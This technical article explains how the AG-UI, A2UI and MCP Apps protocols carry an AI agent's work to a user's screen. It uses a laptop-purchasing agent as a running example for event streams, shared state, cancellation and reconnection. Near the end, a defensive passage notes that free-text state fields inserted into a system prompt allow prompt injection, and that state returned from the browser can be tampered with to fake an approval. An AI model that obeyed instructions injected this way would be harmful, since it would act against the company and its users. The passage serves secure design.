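# Protocols connecting AI agents to user interfaces

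## How an agent reaches the person using it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next request, until the task ends. The model acts through tools, which are pieces of code that the software offers it, such as a product search or a function that places an order. All this usually happens on a server, where the person who gave the task cannot see it. Since 2025, several organisations have published protocols for bringing the agent's work to that person's screen and the person's decisions back to the agent. A protocol is a set of shared rules for the messages that two programs exchange. AG-UI streams an agent's activity to an application. A2UI describes forms, charts and other parts of a screen as data. MCP Apps puts small web applications inside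 chat assistants.

A company might use an agent for purchasing. When an employee asks for computers for three new colleagues, the agent searches suppliers' price lists, compares offers and proposes ordering three laptops at 1,200 euros each, for a total of 3,600 euros. The company wants a person to approve the order before it spends any money.

### Why one request and one answer fall short

In most web applications, the browser requests data, the server returns it, and the exchange ends when the browser displays it, often in under a second. AG-UI's documentation lists several ways in which agents break this pattern. Agents run for a long time and produce intermediate work. They can behave differently each time, so an application cannot know in advance which steps they will take. Their output mixes prose with tool calls and changes to data, and one agent may hand part of a job to another.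 Larger jobs run for hours, but even the purchasing agent has most of these traits. It may spend ten minutes on supplier sites, drop a model that is out of stock, and then need the employee to choose between two others before it can continue.

CopilotKit, the company behind AG-UI, traces the difficulty in *Introducing AG-UI 1.0* to HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, which returns one response per request. This is only part of the difficulty, because a server can send its one response in pieces, as chat assistants do when they show text word by word. The application also has to know what each piece means, and every agent framework (a library for building agents) has had its own way of expressing that. CopilotKit complains that developers therefore ended up maintaining separate code for each framework just to display the agent's work.

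A chat window that shows only text can also make people send more messages than a task needs. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) gives the example of booking a restaurant. The person types four messages, learns that seven o'clock is full, and gets a list of seven free times, but still has no table. A form with a date picker, a time selector and a button would have avoided most of that exchange. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, describe a database search that returns hundreds of rows. The model can summarise the rows, but the person has to send another prompt each time they want to sort them by revenue or see only last week's.

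Both examples come from organisations with a protocol to promote, and neither includes a measurement of how much time people save. Still, the inconvenience is easy to recognise, and in the purchasing case the problem is more serious. An employee who sees only a recommendation for three laptops cannot tell which suppliers the agent searched, which offers it dropped, or whether it is about to place the order.

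### The parties and the technology between them

The employee works with a front end, the application in the browser or on the phone. The agent runs behind it on a server. The agent's software sends text to a model, often run by yet another firm, and the model is connected to the screen only through that software. Other people use agents through a host, an application such as ChatGPT or Claude that runs the conversation and can also display interfaces from outside parties. Those parties run MCP servers, programs that offer tools and resources to AI applications. For example, a laptop supplier could run an MCP server with a tool for searching its stock.

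A company that builds its own purchasing application usually controls both the screen and the agent behind it, while a host that displays pages from outside parties does not control those parties. Much of the difference between the protocols comes from this distinction.

Nearly all the messages between these parties are JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields and values. JSON-RPC is a convention for using JSON to call a function in another program: the caller sends a method name, some parameters and an identifying number, and the reply carries the same number. A request to the laptop supplier's server could look like this, in a form shortened and adapted from an example by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026):

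```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_offers",
    "arguments": { "item": "laptop", "quantity": 3 }
  }
}
```

JSON-RPC suits a single request with a single response. For a long series of updates, a server can use server-sent events, keeping an HTTP response open and writing messages into it that the browser reads as they arrive. These messages travel only from server to browser, so the person's replies go out as new requests. WebSockets, an alternative, keep a single connection open in both directions. The remaining piece is the iframe, a web page embedded in another, which a browser can sandbox so that the inner page cannot read or change the outer one.

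MCP began at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It lets a tool's owner write one server that works with many AI applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits. Some of these are automatic downloads by build systems, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of people involved, but MCP's wide adoption explains why a way of showing interfaces through it drew support quickly.

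### Carrying activity, describing a screen, delivering a page

AG-UI carries the agent's activity to the front end. While the purchasing agent works, its server sends a sequence of typed messages, called events, which report, for example, that a run has begun, that a tool has returned a result, or that the next few words of text are ready. The front end's developer decides how to display them, perhaps as a progress line or a table of offers that fills up row by row. The employee's replies reach the agent through the same protocol. The front end does not have to run in a browser, and AG-UI's documentation mentions terminals, mobile apps and chat platforms such as Slack as possible clients.

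A2UI is a format for describing an interface. When the order needs confirming, the agent sends data that names a card, a line of text with the laptop's model, a number field holding a 3, and a button. The application draws these with its own components, colours and type, and the agent can name only components from a catalog that the application has agreed to draw. The message contains no program code, because Google wanted a format that was "safe like data, but expressive like code". A2UI needs a separate transport, which according to InfoQ (2026) can be AG-UI, MCP, a WebSocket, an ordinary web request, or A2A, a protocol from Google for messages between agents.

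MCP Apps delivers a prebuilt interface. Suppose the laptop supplier has a web page for comparing and configuring machines. It places the page on its MCP server and adds the page's address to the description of its search tool. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host can load the page even before the model calls the tool. The host then typically shows the page in a sandboxed iframe inside the conversation, and the page and the host exchange JSON-RPC messages. If the host doesn't support MCP Apps, the tool still works and returns text.

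People confuse the names AG-UI and A2UI often enough that CopilotKit's documentation has a note about it. AG-UI stands for Agent–User Interaction, whereas the "UI" in A2UI means "user interface". The specification, A2UI (2025), gives the full name as "Agent to UI". An application can use AG-UI without receiving A2UI messages, for example if the agent sends only text and the developer has designed every screen by hand. It can also receive A2UI messages without using AG-UI.

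The boundaries between these protocols are not strict. CopilotKit's *AG-UI Overview* sorts the field into layers, with AG-UI between agent and user, MCP between agent and tools, and A2A between agent and agent. MCP Apps cuts across these layers because it lets a tool's owner display a page directly on the user's screen. That page can also request tool calls and add to what the model reads. Version 1.0 of A2UI likewise adds function calls in both directions, so a reservation picker can check availability while the person is using it (Motwani, 2026, *A2UI 1.0*). Still, a developer who uses only one of AG-UI, MCP Apps and A2UI will find a good deal missing. For example, AG-UI does not specify what an order form looks like, and A2UI needs a separate transport to deliver one.

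This is why products combine them. The company's purchasing application could keep an AG-UI connection to its agent for the whole job and show the search as it proceeds. The confirmation card could arrive as an A2UI message in the same stream. *Google's A2UI turns AI agent replies into forms, maps and cards* (Rijo, 2026) describes this arrangement for Google's and CopilotKit's software. If the employee wanted more memory in the machines, the application could act as a host and open the supplier's configurator as an MCP App; the AG-UI readme lists MCP Apps as a supported interface format. At least one toolkit, adk-ui, offers all three and recommends A2UI as the cleanest starting point, AG-UI for applications that need a stream of events, and MCP Apps for work inside a host.

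The nesting can also run the other way. Motwani, who manages A2UI at Google, points out that A2UI's drawing software for the web works inside an MCP App. Alation, a data company, uses A2UI for feeds of charts and figures that have nearly the same layout in its own product and in a conversation with Claude. Because the drawing happens inside the embedded page, the page supplies the components and the chat assistant provides little more than the frame.

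### Who made them, and which versions are current

CopilotKit, which makes software for building agents into applications, launched AG-UI in 2025. The protocol grew out of its work with LangChain and CrewAI, the makers of two agent frameworks. CopilotKit's launch text, *Introducing AG-UI*, described the protocol as a single sequence of JSON events sent over standard HTTP, which is still a fair summary. Version 1.0, released on 30 September 2026, added a specification of the rules for handling messages. According to AG-UI's list of changes, earlier versions defined the shape of each message, but the handling rules existed only in the behaviour of CopilotKit's TypeScript client. Anyone who wrote a client in another language had to work out the rules from that client's code. A draft of version 1.1 is open and so far contains no changes.

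CopilotKit names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as adopters of AG-UI. This is the company's own list, and "adopted" can mean anything from a trial integration to a finished product. A first-hand source for Microsoft is Roth's (2026) *AG-UI Protocol now has a first-class .NET SDK*, which announced a software kit for the firm's .NET platform five days before version 1.0 came out.

MCP Apps grew out of two incompatible ways to show web pages in a chat, one from the open-source project MCP-UI and the other from OpenAI's Apps SDK. On 21 November 2025, MCP maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the creators of MCP-UI, published a joint proposal to replace both with one standard. It became MCP's first official extension on 26 January 2026. Claude, the open-source assistant Goose and a preview edition of Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code supported it that day, and ChatGPT support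 was promised within the week. By October, *MCP Apps with Spring AI* (Beaufumé, 2026), a guide by an independent developer, listed ChatGPT among the applications that display such pages.

MCP's version dates can be misleading for MCP Apps, because extensions now have their own versions, separate from the core protocol's. The core protocol received a large revision on 28 July 2026, but the MCP Apps specification marked as stable in Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* is dated 26 January 2026. A successor is in draft, and in June the readme of the official software kit still pointed to the January text.

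Google had been building A2UI for some of its own products before it made the project public on 15 December 2025, at version 0.8 and under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. CopilotKit contributed to it and had AG-UI ready to carry A2UI messages on the first day. Google released version 0.9 on 17 April 2026 and version 1.0, which it calls the first stable version, on 11 November 2026. Many web pages still repeat the outdated description InfoQ gave in July, when 0.9.1 was the version for production use and 1.0 was a release candidate.

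Products take longer to change. According to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Google's Gemini Enterprise supported version 0.9.1 at the time. ByteDance's Lynx, a framework for building apps across platforms, supported 0.9 and was still adapting to 1.0. Google's drawing software for Android was also at 0.9.1. A developer who writes an agent for A2UI 1.0 in late 2026 will therefore have to check whether each application supports that version.

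## The AG-UI event stream

In an AG-UI exchange, the front end sends one request, called the run input, and the agent's server replies with one ordered stream of typed events that lasts until the run ends. The run input contains everything the server will receive about the conversation. A September 2026 draft of AG-UI's architecture rules out any side channel, so a recording of the run inputs and their events is enough to reconstruct what information the front end had at every moment. A company could use such a recording to check what information had reached the front end when an employee approved 3,600 euros of laptops, but not how the front end displayed it.

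The specification calls the sender of events a producer and the reader a consumer, because a proxy or a recorder can take either role. In the purchasing application, the producer is the agent's server and the consumer is the client, a software library in the front end that checks events before the rest of the application uses them.

### What the front end sends

The run input has ten fields, and only the first three below are mandatory.

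| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `threadId` | Identifier of the conversation | The same for every run about these laptops |
| `runId` | Identifier of this run | `run-1` |
| `messages` | The conversation so far | The employee's request for three laptops |
| `parentRunId` | The run that started this one | Absent, since a person started it |
| `protocolVersion` | The version the client uses | `1.0` |
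| `tools` | Tools that the front end can execute itself | A function that opens an offer on screen |
| `context` | Information for the model to read | A budget of 1,300 euros per machine |
| `state` | The last agreed copy of the shared state | The draft order |
| `forwardedProps` | Application data for the agent's software | A cost-centre code |
| `resume` | Answers to a previous run's interrupts | An approval |

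The server has to treat `messages` as the complete history because AG-UI has no other way to send it earlier messages. This gives the front end a good deal of influence over the agent's memory. If the front end omits the employee's remark that the machines need German keyboards, the agent cannot take it into account. Messages can also include images, audio and documents. If the employee attaches a photo of an old laptop and the model reads only text, the server must skip the photo and continue the run.

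### A run, event by event

In the stream below, the purchasing agent searches for laptops and recommends one. The format follows AG-UI's *Events* and the worked example in AG-UI's *HTTP + Server-Sent Events*.

```json
{"type":"RUN_STARTED","threadId":"thr-7","runId":"run-1","protocolVersion":"1.0"}
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_START","toolCallId":"call-1","toolCallName":"search_offers"}
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_ARGS","toolCallId":"call-1","delta":"{\"item\":\"lap"}
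{"type":"TOOL_CALL_ARGS","toolCallId":"call-1","delta":"top\",\"quantity\":3}"}
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_END","toolCallId":"call-1"}
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_RESULT","messageId":"msg-1","toolCallId":"call-1","content":"6 offers, best match 1200 EUR"}
{"type":"TEXT_MESSAGE_START","messageId":"msg-2","role":"assistant"}
{"type":"TEXT_MESSAGE_CONTENT","messageId":"msg-2","delta":"I suggest three laptops "}
{"type":"TEXT_MESSAGE_CONTENT","messageId":"msg-2","delta":"at 1,200 euros each."}
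{"type":"TEXT_MESSAGE_END","messageId":"msg-2"}
{"type":"RUN_FINISHED","threadId":"thr-7","runId":"run-1","outcome":{"type":"success"}}
```

The tool call and the text message follow the same pattern. One event opens the item and describes it, further events add fragments, and a last event closes it. AG-UI's *Streaming Messages* applies this pattern to text, tool calls and reasoning. The client joins the fragments in the order they arrive and must not sort events by their optional timestamps. Neither fragment of the search arguments is valid JSON by itself, but together they give `{"item":"laptop","quantity":3}`.

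The server can mix items in the stream, such as by opening a tool call while a message is still streaming, because the client uses `toolCallId` and `messageId` to put each fragment in its place. Under AG-UI's streaming rules, the server must close every item before it finishes the run. The server can also send chunks, a shorthand that needs no separate opening and closing events. The first chunk of a message includes the message's identifier, later chunks can omit it, and the client expands them all into the longer form.

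`TOOL_CALL_END` means only that the tool call's arguments are complete. They may be invalid, and the tool may not have done anything yet. The result arrives separately, as a message with its own identifier. A front-end developer could easily misread the event. If the tool were `place_order` rather than `search_offers`, a screen that showed "ordered" at `TOOL_CALL_END` could be wrong.

The application creates a `threadId` and keeps it for the whole conversation, while a `runId` belongs to one run. A `messageId` must be unique within the thread, because a later run may send the same message again. Clients must never try to extract information from these identifiers.

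### The eight families

AG-UI's *The event model* describes 31 event types in eight families, while an older page in the same documentation still gives 16. The only events a server has to send are those that open and close a run, but a client has to accept all 31, even those it doesn't use.

The family for runs and steps contains `RUN_STARTED`, `RUN_FINISHED`, `RUN_ERROR` and a pair of events that mark the start and end of a step, such as "compare offers". A step only labels a stretch of the stream, and steps can overlap, so a front end cannot assume that a tool call during "compare offers" belongs to that step. The event that ends a run can also report how many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) the run used. Some providers include cached text in the input total while others list it separately, so AG-UI prescribes one way to add up the tokens. The total covers work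 that the agent gave to subagents within the run, but not work that it started as a separate run, so the company has to add up the runs to find the cost of the whole purchase.

Text messages and tool calls are two more event families. Since version 1.0, a tool result can contain documents and images as well as text, so a search could return a supplier's PDF. A call to a frontend tool uses the same opening and closing events, but the application executes the tool and sends the result with the next run's input.

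Reasoning events carry text about the model's thinking, or an encrypted version that the client stores and returns without reading it. State events synchronize the shared state, such as the draft order, between the agent and the client by sending either a full copy or a list of changes. A separate state event resends the conversation.

Activity events describe progress as structured data. The purchasing agent could use them to fill a small table of suppliers searched and offers found. The client keeps these tables among the messages but has to remove them before it sends the next run input. If the employee then asks why the agent dropped the second offer in the table, the model may be unable to identify it unless a tool result or the text also contains that information.

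When the agent delegates work to a subagent in the same run, the resulting events can carry a `subagentRunId`. The value is new for each invocation, so the front end can show two searches by the same subagent separately. The last family of events consists of `RAW`, which wraps an event from another system, and `CUSTOM`, which carries a name and a value that the application's developer defines. A custom event for a price alert, for example, is useful only if the front end has code to handle its name.

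### How a run ends

AG-UI's *Key Changes* records that version 1.0 added an optional outcome to `RUN_FINISHED`. The outcome can be success, interrupt or cancelled. A missing outcome counts as success, so servers from before 1.0 remain valid. An interrupt means the agent is waiting for outside input, such as an approval.

A run is cancelled if the person, the application's code or a server limit stops it on purpose. If the employee stops the search after two of six suppliers, the server must not report success, because a client that treated the run as completed would present a comparison of two suppliers as the whole market. The client must not show a failure either, since the employee asked for the stop.

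CopilotKit and the other maintainers had to include the cancelled outcome in version 1.0 because they could not have added it safely later. A client removes any outcome it doesn't recognise, and treats a run with no outcome as successful. Any new outcome would have the same problem. For example, if version 1.3 added one for runs that exceeded their budget, every client built for 1.0 would show those runs as successful.

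A run can finish successfully without completing the task, as happens when it stops at a frontend tool call. `RUN_ERROR can arrive after `RUN_FINISHED` if a failure is discovered late, and the client then has to treat the run as failed. A front end that shows a green tick at `RUN_FINISHED` must be able to remove it. If the stream stops without either event, the run is truncated and has no outcome, so the client must not report it as a success or a failure.

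Developers who use the TypeScript client can also miss an ordinary failure. According to AG-UI's migration guide, the function that starts a run returns normally even when the server reports `RUN_ERROR`. Developers have to add code to watch for the error event.

### Unknown events, malformed values and versions

A client built for 1.0 will eventually receive events from a newer server. It drops any event whose type it doesn't recognise. If it doesn't recognise a field, it removes that field and keeps the rest of the event. In both cases it should warn the developer. But if a known field has a value of the wrong type, such as a number for `messageId`, the client must fail the run. According to AG-UI's September draft, this is because the protocol grows by adding event types, whereas a number in a text field is a bug. A client that quietly repaired the number would hide the bug until it caused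 a problem that was harder to diagnose.

Before the client removes anything, it passes the stream through middleware, which is code that translates or observes events. This order lets the client translate the reasoning events that pre-1.0 servers send, which it would otherwise discard as unknown.

The maintainers' software did not follow all these rules when they wrote that draft. The Python and .NET libraries could read events but had no stage that removed unknown fields, and the TypeScript client failed a run over an unknown message role that it should have removed. The migration guide still describes the Python and .NET libraries as tolerant of unknown material, so strictness may vary by language.

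The maintainers generate all three libraries' data types from one JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the fields each event can have. Such a schema checks one event at a time, so every line of the laptop trace would still pass if someone shuffled them and put the result before the call. The schema also cannot specify which message a chunk without an identifier continues, since that depends on the chunks before it, or require a client to issue a warning.

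The schema is also too strict for a running application because it rejects fields that the protocol doesn't describe. This check is useful in tests, but a client that applied it to incoming events would break as soon as a newer server added a field, and AG-UI warns developers against doing this in its notes on the schema files. This is why the rules for behaviour in version 1.0 are in prose.

At the start of a run, the client puts its version number in the run input, and the server puts its own in `RUN_STARTED`. A missing number indicates software from before 1.0. Under AG-UI's versioning rules, a 1.0 server must serve a run from a 1.1 client, because minor versions only add things. In Python and TypeScript, a developer who builds `RUN_STARTED` by hand has to include the version number, or the server will appear to predate 1.0.

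AG-UI's documentation contradicts itself about how old clients handle events from new servers. According to the migration guide, clients from before 1.0 ignore unknown events. But according to the instructions for Google's JavaScript agent kit, ADK, older clients reject subagent events before any application code runs. The ADK instructions are probably more reliable, because the ADK integration leaves subagent events off by default.

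### Transports

By default, the client sends the run input as an HTTP POST request and receives a stream of server-sent events, each containing one AG-UI event in JSON. If the server rejects the input, it returns an HTTP error and no stream. Once the stream has begun, the server has already sent status code 200 (success), so it can report a later failure only inside the stream, as a `RUN_ERROR` event. Monitoring software that counts HTTP errors will miss many failed runs for this reason.

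The optional second transport uses Protobuf, a compact binary format. The request stays the same, except that the client indicates it can read binary replies, and the server puts a four-byte length before each event. AG-UI's *HTTP + Protobuf* (September draft) acknowledges that this format loses some information. The decoder skips unknown fields without warning. If a faulty server leaves out required text, the client receives an empty string and continues, whereas the same mistake in JSON would end the run.

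Developers can also use another channel, such as a WebSocket. AG-UI's September draft mainly requires that the channel deliver all events in their original order. AG-UI defines no login or credential, so each application has to arrange authentication. The default transport offers no way to rejoin a broken stream.

### Frameworks that produce AG-UI events

Microsoft's documentation says the AG-UI integration of its Agent Framework can turn an agent inside one application into a service for several web and mobile clients. Microsoft released the integration's Python package, *agent-framework-ag-ui 1.8.1* (2026), on 12 November with the label "Production/Stable". Publishers choose that label themselves, but it shows that Microsoft no longer considers the package experimental.

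Pydantic AI, a Python framework, can expose an agent as an AG-UI server with a single function call. According to its AG-UI page in March 2026, it supported all features of the specification. Version 1.0 came out half a year later, so that claim cannot cover everything in the current version.

The TypeScript library TanStack AI uses AG-UI events as its own streaming format. It once added a `model` field to every event, which a 1.0 client would remove because the protocol doesn't describe it. TanStack's *Event metadata* now tells developers to put such extra data in the event's `metadata`, which AG-UI leaves open for this purpose, so that clients won't remove it.

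Amazon Bedrock AgentCore hosts agents. In AWS sample code, a short server program passes the run input to the agent and encodes each event in a format the client accepts. AgentCore also provides authentication, which AG-UI leaves out.

All these descriptions come from the frameworks' makers, and none includes figures on how many applications use the integrations. AG-UI also has competitors, including the stream format of Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building chat interfaces. Tirea's *Run API* mentions adapters for both, so developers using that small framework can switch between them.

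### Stopping and steering a run

Suppose the employee notices after two minutes that the agent is searching for 13-inch laptops, although the new colleagues need larger screens. AG-UI gives the employee no way to tell the agent this during the run. The client sends only one message per exchange, and AG-UI's rules forbid a server from requiring another before the run ends. If the agent needs an answer, it ends the run and receives the answer at the start of the next run. The employee must either wait for the run to end or stop it and start again with a corrected request.

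AG-UI specifies how a server reports a cancelled run, but it has no message for a front end to request cancellation, so stopping a run requires something outside the protocol. The server may keep working after the connection closes, so an employee who closes the browser tab to prevent an order may not prevent it. The ADK integration specifies where to record failures that occur after the client has disconnected.

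Frameworks therefore add their own ways to cancel a run. The tRPC Group's agent framework has a separate web address for cancellation, next to the one for the conversation. Tirea has one address for cancelling a run and another for sending it further input. If a request contains only a person's decisions, the Tirea server first tries to pass them to the run in progress. These additions solve the problem within each framework, but a stop button written for one will not work with the other. They also weaken the guarantee that a recording of the AG-UI exchange is complete, because the employee's command to stop is sent outside it.

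Starting a second run to correct the first is not a dependable alternative, because the ADK integration refuses a second run by the same user on the same thread while the first is active. AG-UI's overview lists "agent steering", in which a user redirects the agent in real time, under the heading "today & upcoming". Given the rules of 1.0, it must be upcoming. A separate draft proposal would only let people annotate the stream with notes or a thumbs-down.

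The restriction does make servers simpler, because they never have to match a new message with a run that is already in progress, perhaps on another machine. A transport proposed for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, instead keeps a stream open for the whole session. The client can send further messages while the agent works, including one to cancel, and the agent can ask for permission on the open stream. But the transport requires HTTP/2, and the server has to keep track of connections and sessions. A standard way to interrupt an agent is hardly worth this extra work for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but it would be for an agent that spends ten minutes looking for laptops and may then order them.

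## Shared state and recovery after a lost connection

The employee cannot correct the agent through AG-UI during a run, but may still be able to edit the draft order on the screen. That order can be part of the shared state, a structured record that the front end and the agent both hold and may change. AG-UI's *State* gives a plan, a form and a document in progress as typical examples.

A record has one place for the quantity, so the front end can connect a number field to it and the server can check it without calling a model. The record also outlasts the run, because the client sends its current value back with the next run's input. If the order were kept only in the chat text, the front end would have to extract the quantity from a sentence before showing it in a form, and if the employee wrote "make it two", the model would have to work out what "it" meant. After a few such corrections,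 anyone who wanted to know the current order would have to read the whole conversation.

### Snapshots and deltas

The server can update the record in two ways. A `STATE_SNAPSHOT` event contains the whole record, which replaces the client's entire copy. A `STATE_DELTA` event contains only changes, written as a JSON Patch (RFC 6902), a list of operations that the client applies in order. AG-UI's *State Management* lists six operations: add, remove, replace, move, copy and test. Deltas save bandwidth when a large record changes often.

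Suppose the draft order starts like this:

```json
{ "item": "laptop", "quantity": 3, "unitPrice": 1200, "total": 3600 }
```

The agent then finds that the supplier gives a discount for three machines, and its server sends a delta:

```json
{"type":"STATE_DELTA","delta":[
  {"op":"replace","path":"/unitPrice","value":1150},
  {"op":"replace","path":"/total","value":3450}
]}
```

The client's copy becomes:

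```json
{ "item": "laptop", "quantity": 3, "unitPrice": 1150, "total": 3450 }
```

AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas*, a draft of the rules for version 1.0, requires the client to apply a patch completely or not at all. If a patch changed a price from 1,200 and then tried to update a `total` field that didn't exist, the second operation would fail and the price would stay at 1,200. This protection is weakened by another rule, under which the client skips any operation whose name it doesn't recognise and applies the rest. If a future standard added a multiplication operation and the server used it to update the total, an older client would show the new price beside the old total.

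If the discount patch is lost, the employee keeps seeing 1,200 and 3,600 euros. A later patch that adds a delivery date will still apply because it doesn't touch the price, and a delta has no version number that would reveal the gap. The client detects a problem only if a later patch depends on something the lost one created. It must then warn the developer, but it may continue the run with its old copy. A patch that arrives but fails to apply also leaves the client's copy out of date. The error can also spread to the server, because the next run's input includes the old price as the starting value.

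The next snapshot repairs the front end's copy of the state. AG-UI's guide to state management says front ends can request a snapshot, but AG-UI's *Event Patterns* allows no such message during a run. The front end must therefore either wait for the server to send one or start another run. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that servers send a snapshot at the start of a run that continues an old thread.

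### When both sides change the order

While the agent is checking delivery times, the employee learns that one of the new colleagues already has a laptop, and changes the quantity from three to two. The front end updates its copy and shows a total of 2,300 euros. The agent's server still has a quantity of three, because the edit will reach it only with the next run.

The server then sends a snapshot with the delivery date, a quantity of three and a total of 3,450 euros. The client must replace its copy with this snapshot, which overwrites the employee's quantity of two. It gives no warning because no operation has failed. The next run's input will list the quantity as three, so the agent will never learn that the employee changed anything.

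If the server had sent only the delivery date as a delta, the employee's quantity of two would have stayed in the record and been sent to the agent with the next run. But a delta can also make the record inconsistent. If it adds a delivery charge of 60 euros and sets the total to 3,510, the record will list two laptops with the total for three.

The front end can also erase the agent's data. In the example in CopilotKit's *Shared State*, the front end saves a user's preferences by writing the whole state object, so the code copies the agent's notes into that object. If a developer left out that step, saving the preferences would delete the notes.

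AG-UI's advice on conflicts is to "implement strategies" for resolving them, without naming any. An application has several options:

- **Locking.** An example in assistant-ui's *Agent state*, part of the documentation of a library for chat interfaces, disables the edit button while the agent is running. This is safe but annoying during a ten-minute search. A milder version divides the fields between the two sides. CopilotKit offers one kind of state that only the front end can write and another that only the agent can write, so the quantity could belong to the employee and the list of offers to the agent.
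- **Version checks.** The server adds a revision number to the record and raises it with every change. The front end keeps the employee's edit separately, along with the revision that was on screen, and sends both with the next run. If the revision has changed since, the server can ask the employee what to do.
- **The test operation.** A patch can begin with `{"op":"test","path":"/quantity","value":3}`. If the client's copy says two, the test fails and the client rejects the whole patch. The edit survives, but the employee doesn't see the delivery charge, and the server doesn't find out. A snapshot would still overwrite everything.
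- **Merge rules.** The front end keeps the employee's edits outside the shared copy and reapplies them after each snapshot, taking the quantity from the employee and the price from the agent, and then recalculates the total.

Merging works well for unrelated fields, but here the supplier gave the discount for three machines. The merged record would show two laptops at 1,150 euros, which nobody offered. Version checks seem better for an order because they pass the conflict to a person, or at least to code that knows about the discount. With any of these methods, the agent keeps working with three laptops until the next run. An application that lets the agent place orders during the same run needs a way to stop it before it places one.

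Collaborative editors often use conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which give each change an identity so that all copies become equal once they have received the same changes, in any order. JSON Patch has no comparable mechanism and identifies list items by position, so if the employee deletes the first line of an order, the agent's next patch to `/items/0` changes the wrong product. A CRDT would prevent that, but it would not account for the discount either. It would also need a way to send the employee's changes during a run, which AG-UI lacks.

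### Getting the screen back

If the employee's train enters a tunnel and the browser reloads the page afterwards, the front end needs the conversation and the draft order again. A snapshot can restore the order, and `MESSAGES_SNAPSHOT` restores the conversation. The client replaces any message it already has under the same identifier, adds those it lacks, and deletes those the snapshot omits, except for activity and reasoning messages, which the server may not have. But if the snapshot includes even one activity message, the client must treat the snapshot's activity messages as the complete set and delete any others. A server that restores only the latest progress table therefore causes the client to delete all the earlier ones.

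The server can also replay a thread as several runs on one stream. AG-UI's *Runs and Steps* requires the server to use snapshots to resend anything the client already has. If the server streamed the recommendation again in fragments, the client would append them to the existing message and the employee would see the text twice.

AG-UI thus specifies how a client handles restored material but leaves storage to the implementation. Resuming a stream by sequence number is an optional capability that an agent can declare. In December 2025, *CopilotKit v1.50 Release Announcement* (Tarbert, 2025) listed thread persistence and reliable reconnection among the problems the release addressed, so developers were evidently encountering them.

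Microsoft's Python package for AG-UI saves nothing unless the developer supplies a snapshot store, and the built-in one loses its contents when the server restarts. With a store in place, the front end can send the thread's identifier with an empty message list, and the server returns the saved state, the messages and any unanswered interrupt without running the agent. This is Microsoft's convention, and another AG-UI server might treat the empty list as a new conversation.

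In the same package, a dropped connection can stop the run. The developer can choose to let runs continue, but the server then discards every event a run produces while nobody is connected. An employee who lost the connection in a tunnel would see the last saved result after reconnecting, but none of the steps in between. While such a run is active, the server rejects any other run on the same thread. Without that setting, two browser tabs can write to the same stored thread, and the later write overwrites the earlier one. The server rejects competing runs only within one endpoint on one server process, so a company that runs several copies of the server has to coordinate them itself.

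### Event logs and compaction

An application that needs the intermediate steps can store the event stream. AG-UI's *Serialization* describes how to save the stream, restore a session from it and reattach to a running agent. CopilotKit's sample code writes the events to the application's own storage under the thread's identifier.

A long answer can arrive in hundreds of fragments, so AG-UI provides a function to compact the log. It would join "I suggest three laptops " and "at 1,200 euros each." into one event. The serialization guide also lists merging consecutive state deltas into one snapshot as a common rule, but according to AG-UI's *compactEvents*, the function leaves state events unchanged. A log that consists mostly of changes to the order will hardly shrink unless the developer writes code to merge them.

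Compaction can also change what a replay produces. The function moves any event that arrived during a message to after that message. If a message snapshot arrived halfway through the agent's recommendation, the replay applies it after the complete text and overwrites the second half. Merging state deltas would also erase the record that the price was 1,200 euros before it was 1,150. A company that may need the log to check an approval should keep the original log. JSON is the preferable format because AG-UI's binary format cannot represent several event types.

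Even a complete message history may not restore the whole screen. Microsoft's package sends source citations as custom events, which message snapshots do not include. Unless the application saves the citations separately, a link to a supplier's price page, for example, will be missing after a reload.

### Branching a thread

The employee may want to return to the first set of offers and try a cheaper model without losing the current draft. AG-UI supports this with `parentRunId`, which its serialization guide describes. If the third run's `parentRunId` refers to the first run, the log contains two branches, much as the version-control system Git keeps alternative versions of a program. Entries are added to the log but never removed, so the application can reconstruct the state at any earlier point.

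The specification, however, uses the same field to identify the run that started the current one, and AG-UI's *Run Input* confirms this. Software that reads the log therefore cannot determine from this field whether the third run is an alternative to the second or a job that the first run delegated. The specification's meaning should prevail because it states that it is authoritative on behaviour. A developer who needs branches would be safer recording them in the event's metadata.

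The application has to rebuild the messages and the state as they were after the first run and send them as the new input, because the pointer alone doesn't restore them. Going back also doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the conversation, such as placing an order with a supplier during the second run.

### State that comes back from the user's device

The shared state passes through the employee's browser between runs, where the employee, a browser extension or a script can change it. If the record also had a field `"approved": false`, someone could set it to true, change the unit price to one euro and start the next run. A server that relied on the returned record would treat it as an approved order for three euros. AG-UI therefore requires applications to validate state before they act on it. This includes the front end, which must not, for example, execute text from the state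 as code.

The purchasing server can accept the quantity from the browser after checking that it is a whole number within the employee's limit. It should look up the price again at the supplier, calculate the total itself and read the approval from its own records. Microsoft's package does part of this by not copying the fields it reserves for approvals from the browser's state. Microsoft also warns against trusting the message history any more than that state. A tool result in the history does not prove that the server executed the tool. When the server keeps its own history, the package accepts only new messages from the user and results for tool calls that the server issued.

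Checking types and ranges is not enough if the model reads the state. In CopilotKit's example, the server adds the user's preferences to the system prompt, the text in which a developer instructs the model. If one of those preferences is a free text field, anyone who can fill it in can add instructions to the prompt. Having the server accept only choices from a fixed list would prevent this.

AG-UI also advises servers not to put secrets in state. The browser receives the whole record, including fields that aren't shown on the screen, so the password for the supplier's ordering system and the highest price the company is willing to pay should stay on the server. Stored snapshots also need protection because they can contain private messages and tool results. Microsoft leaves their encryption and access control to the application, and warns against treating a thread's identifier as a password,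 since anyone who guessed `thr-7` could then read the laptop order.

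## Pausing for a human decision and resuming

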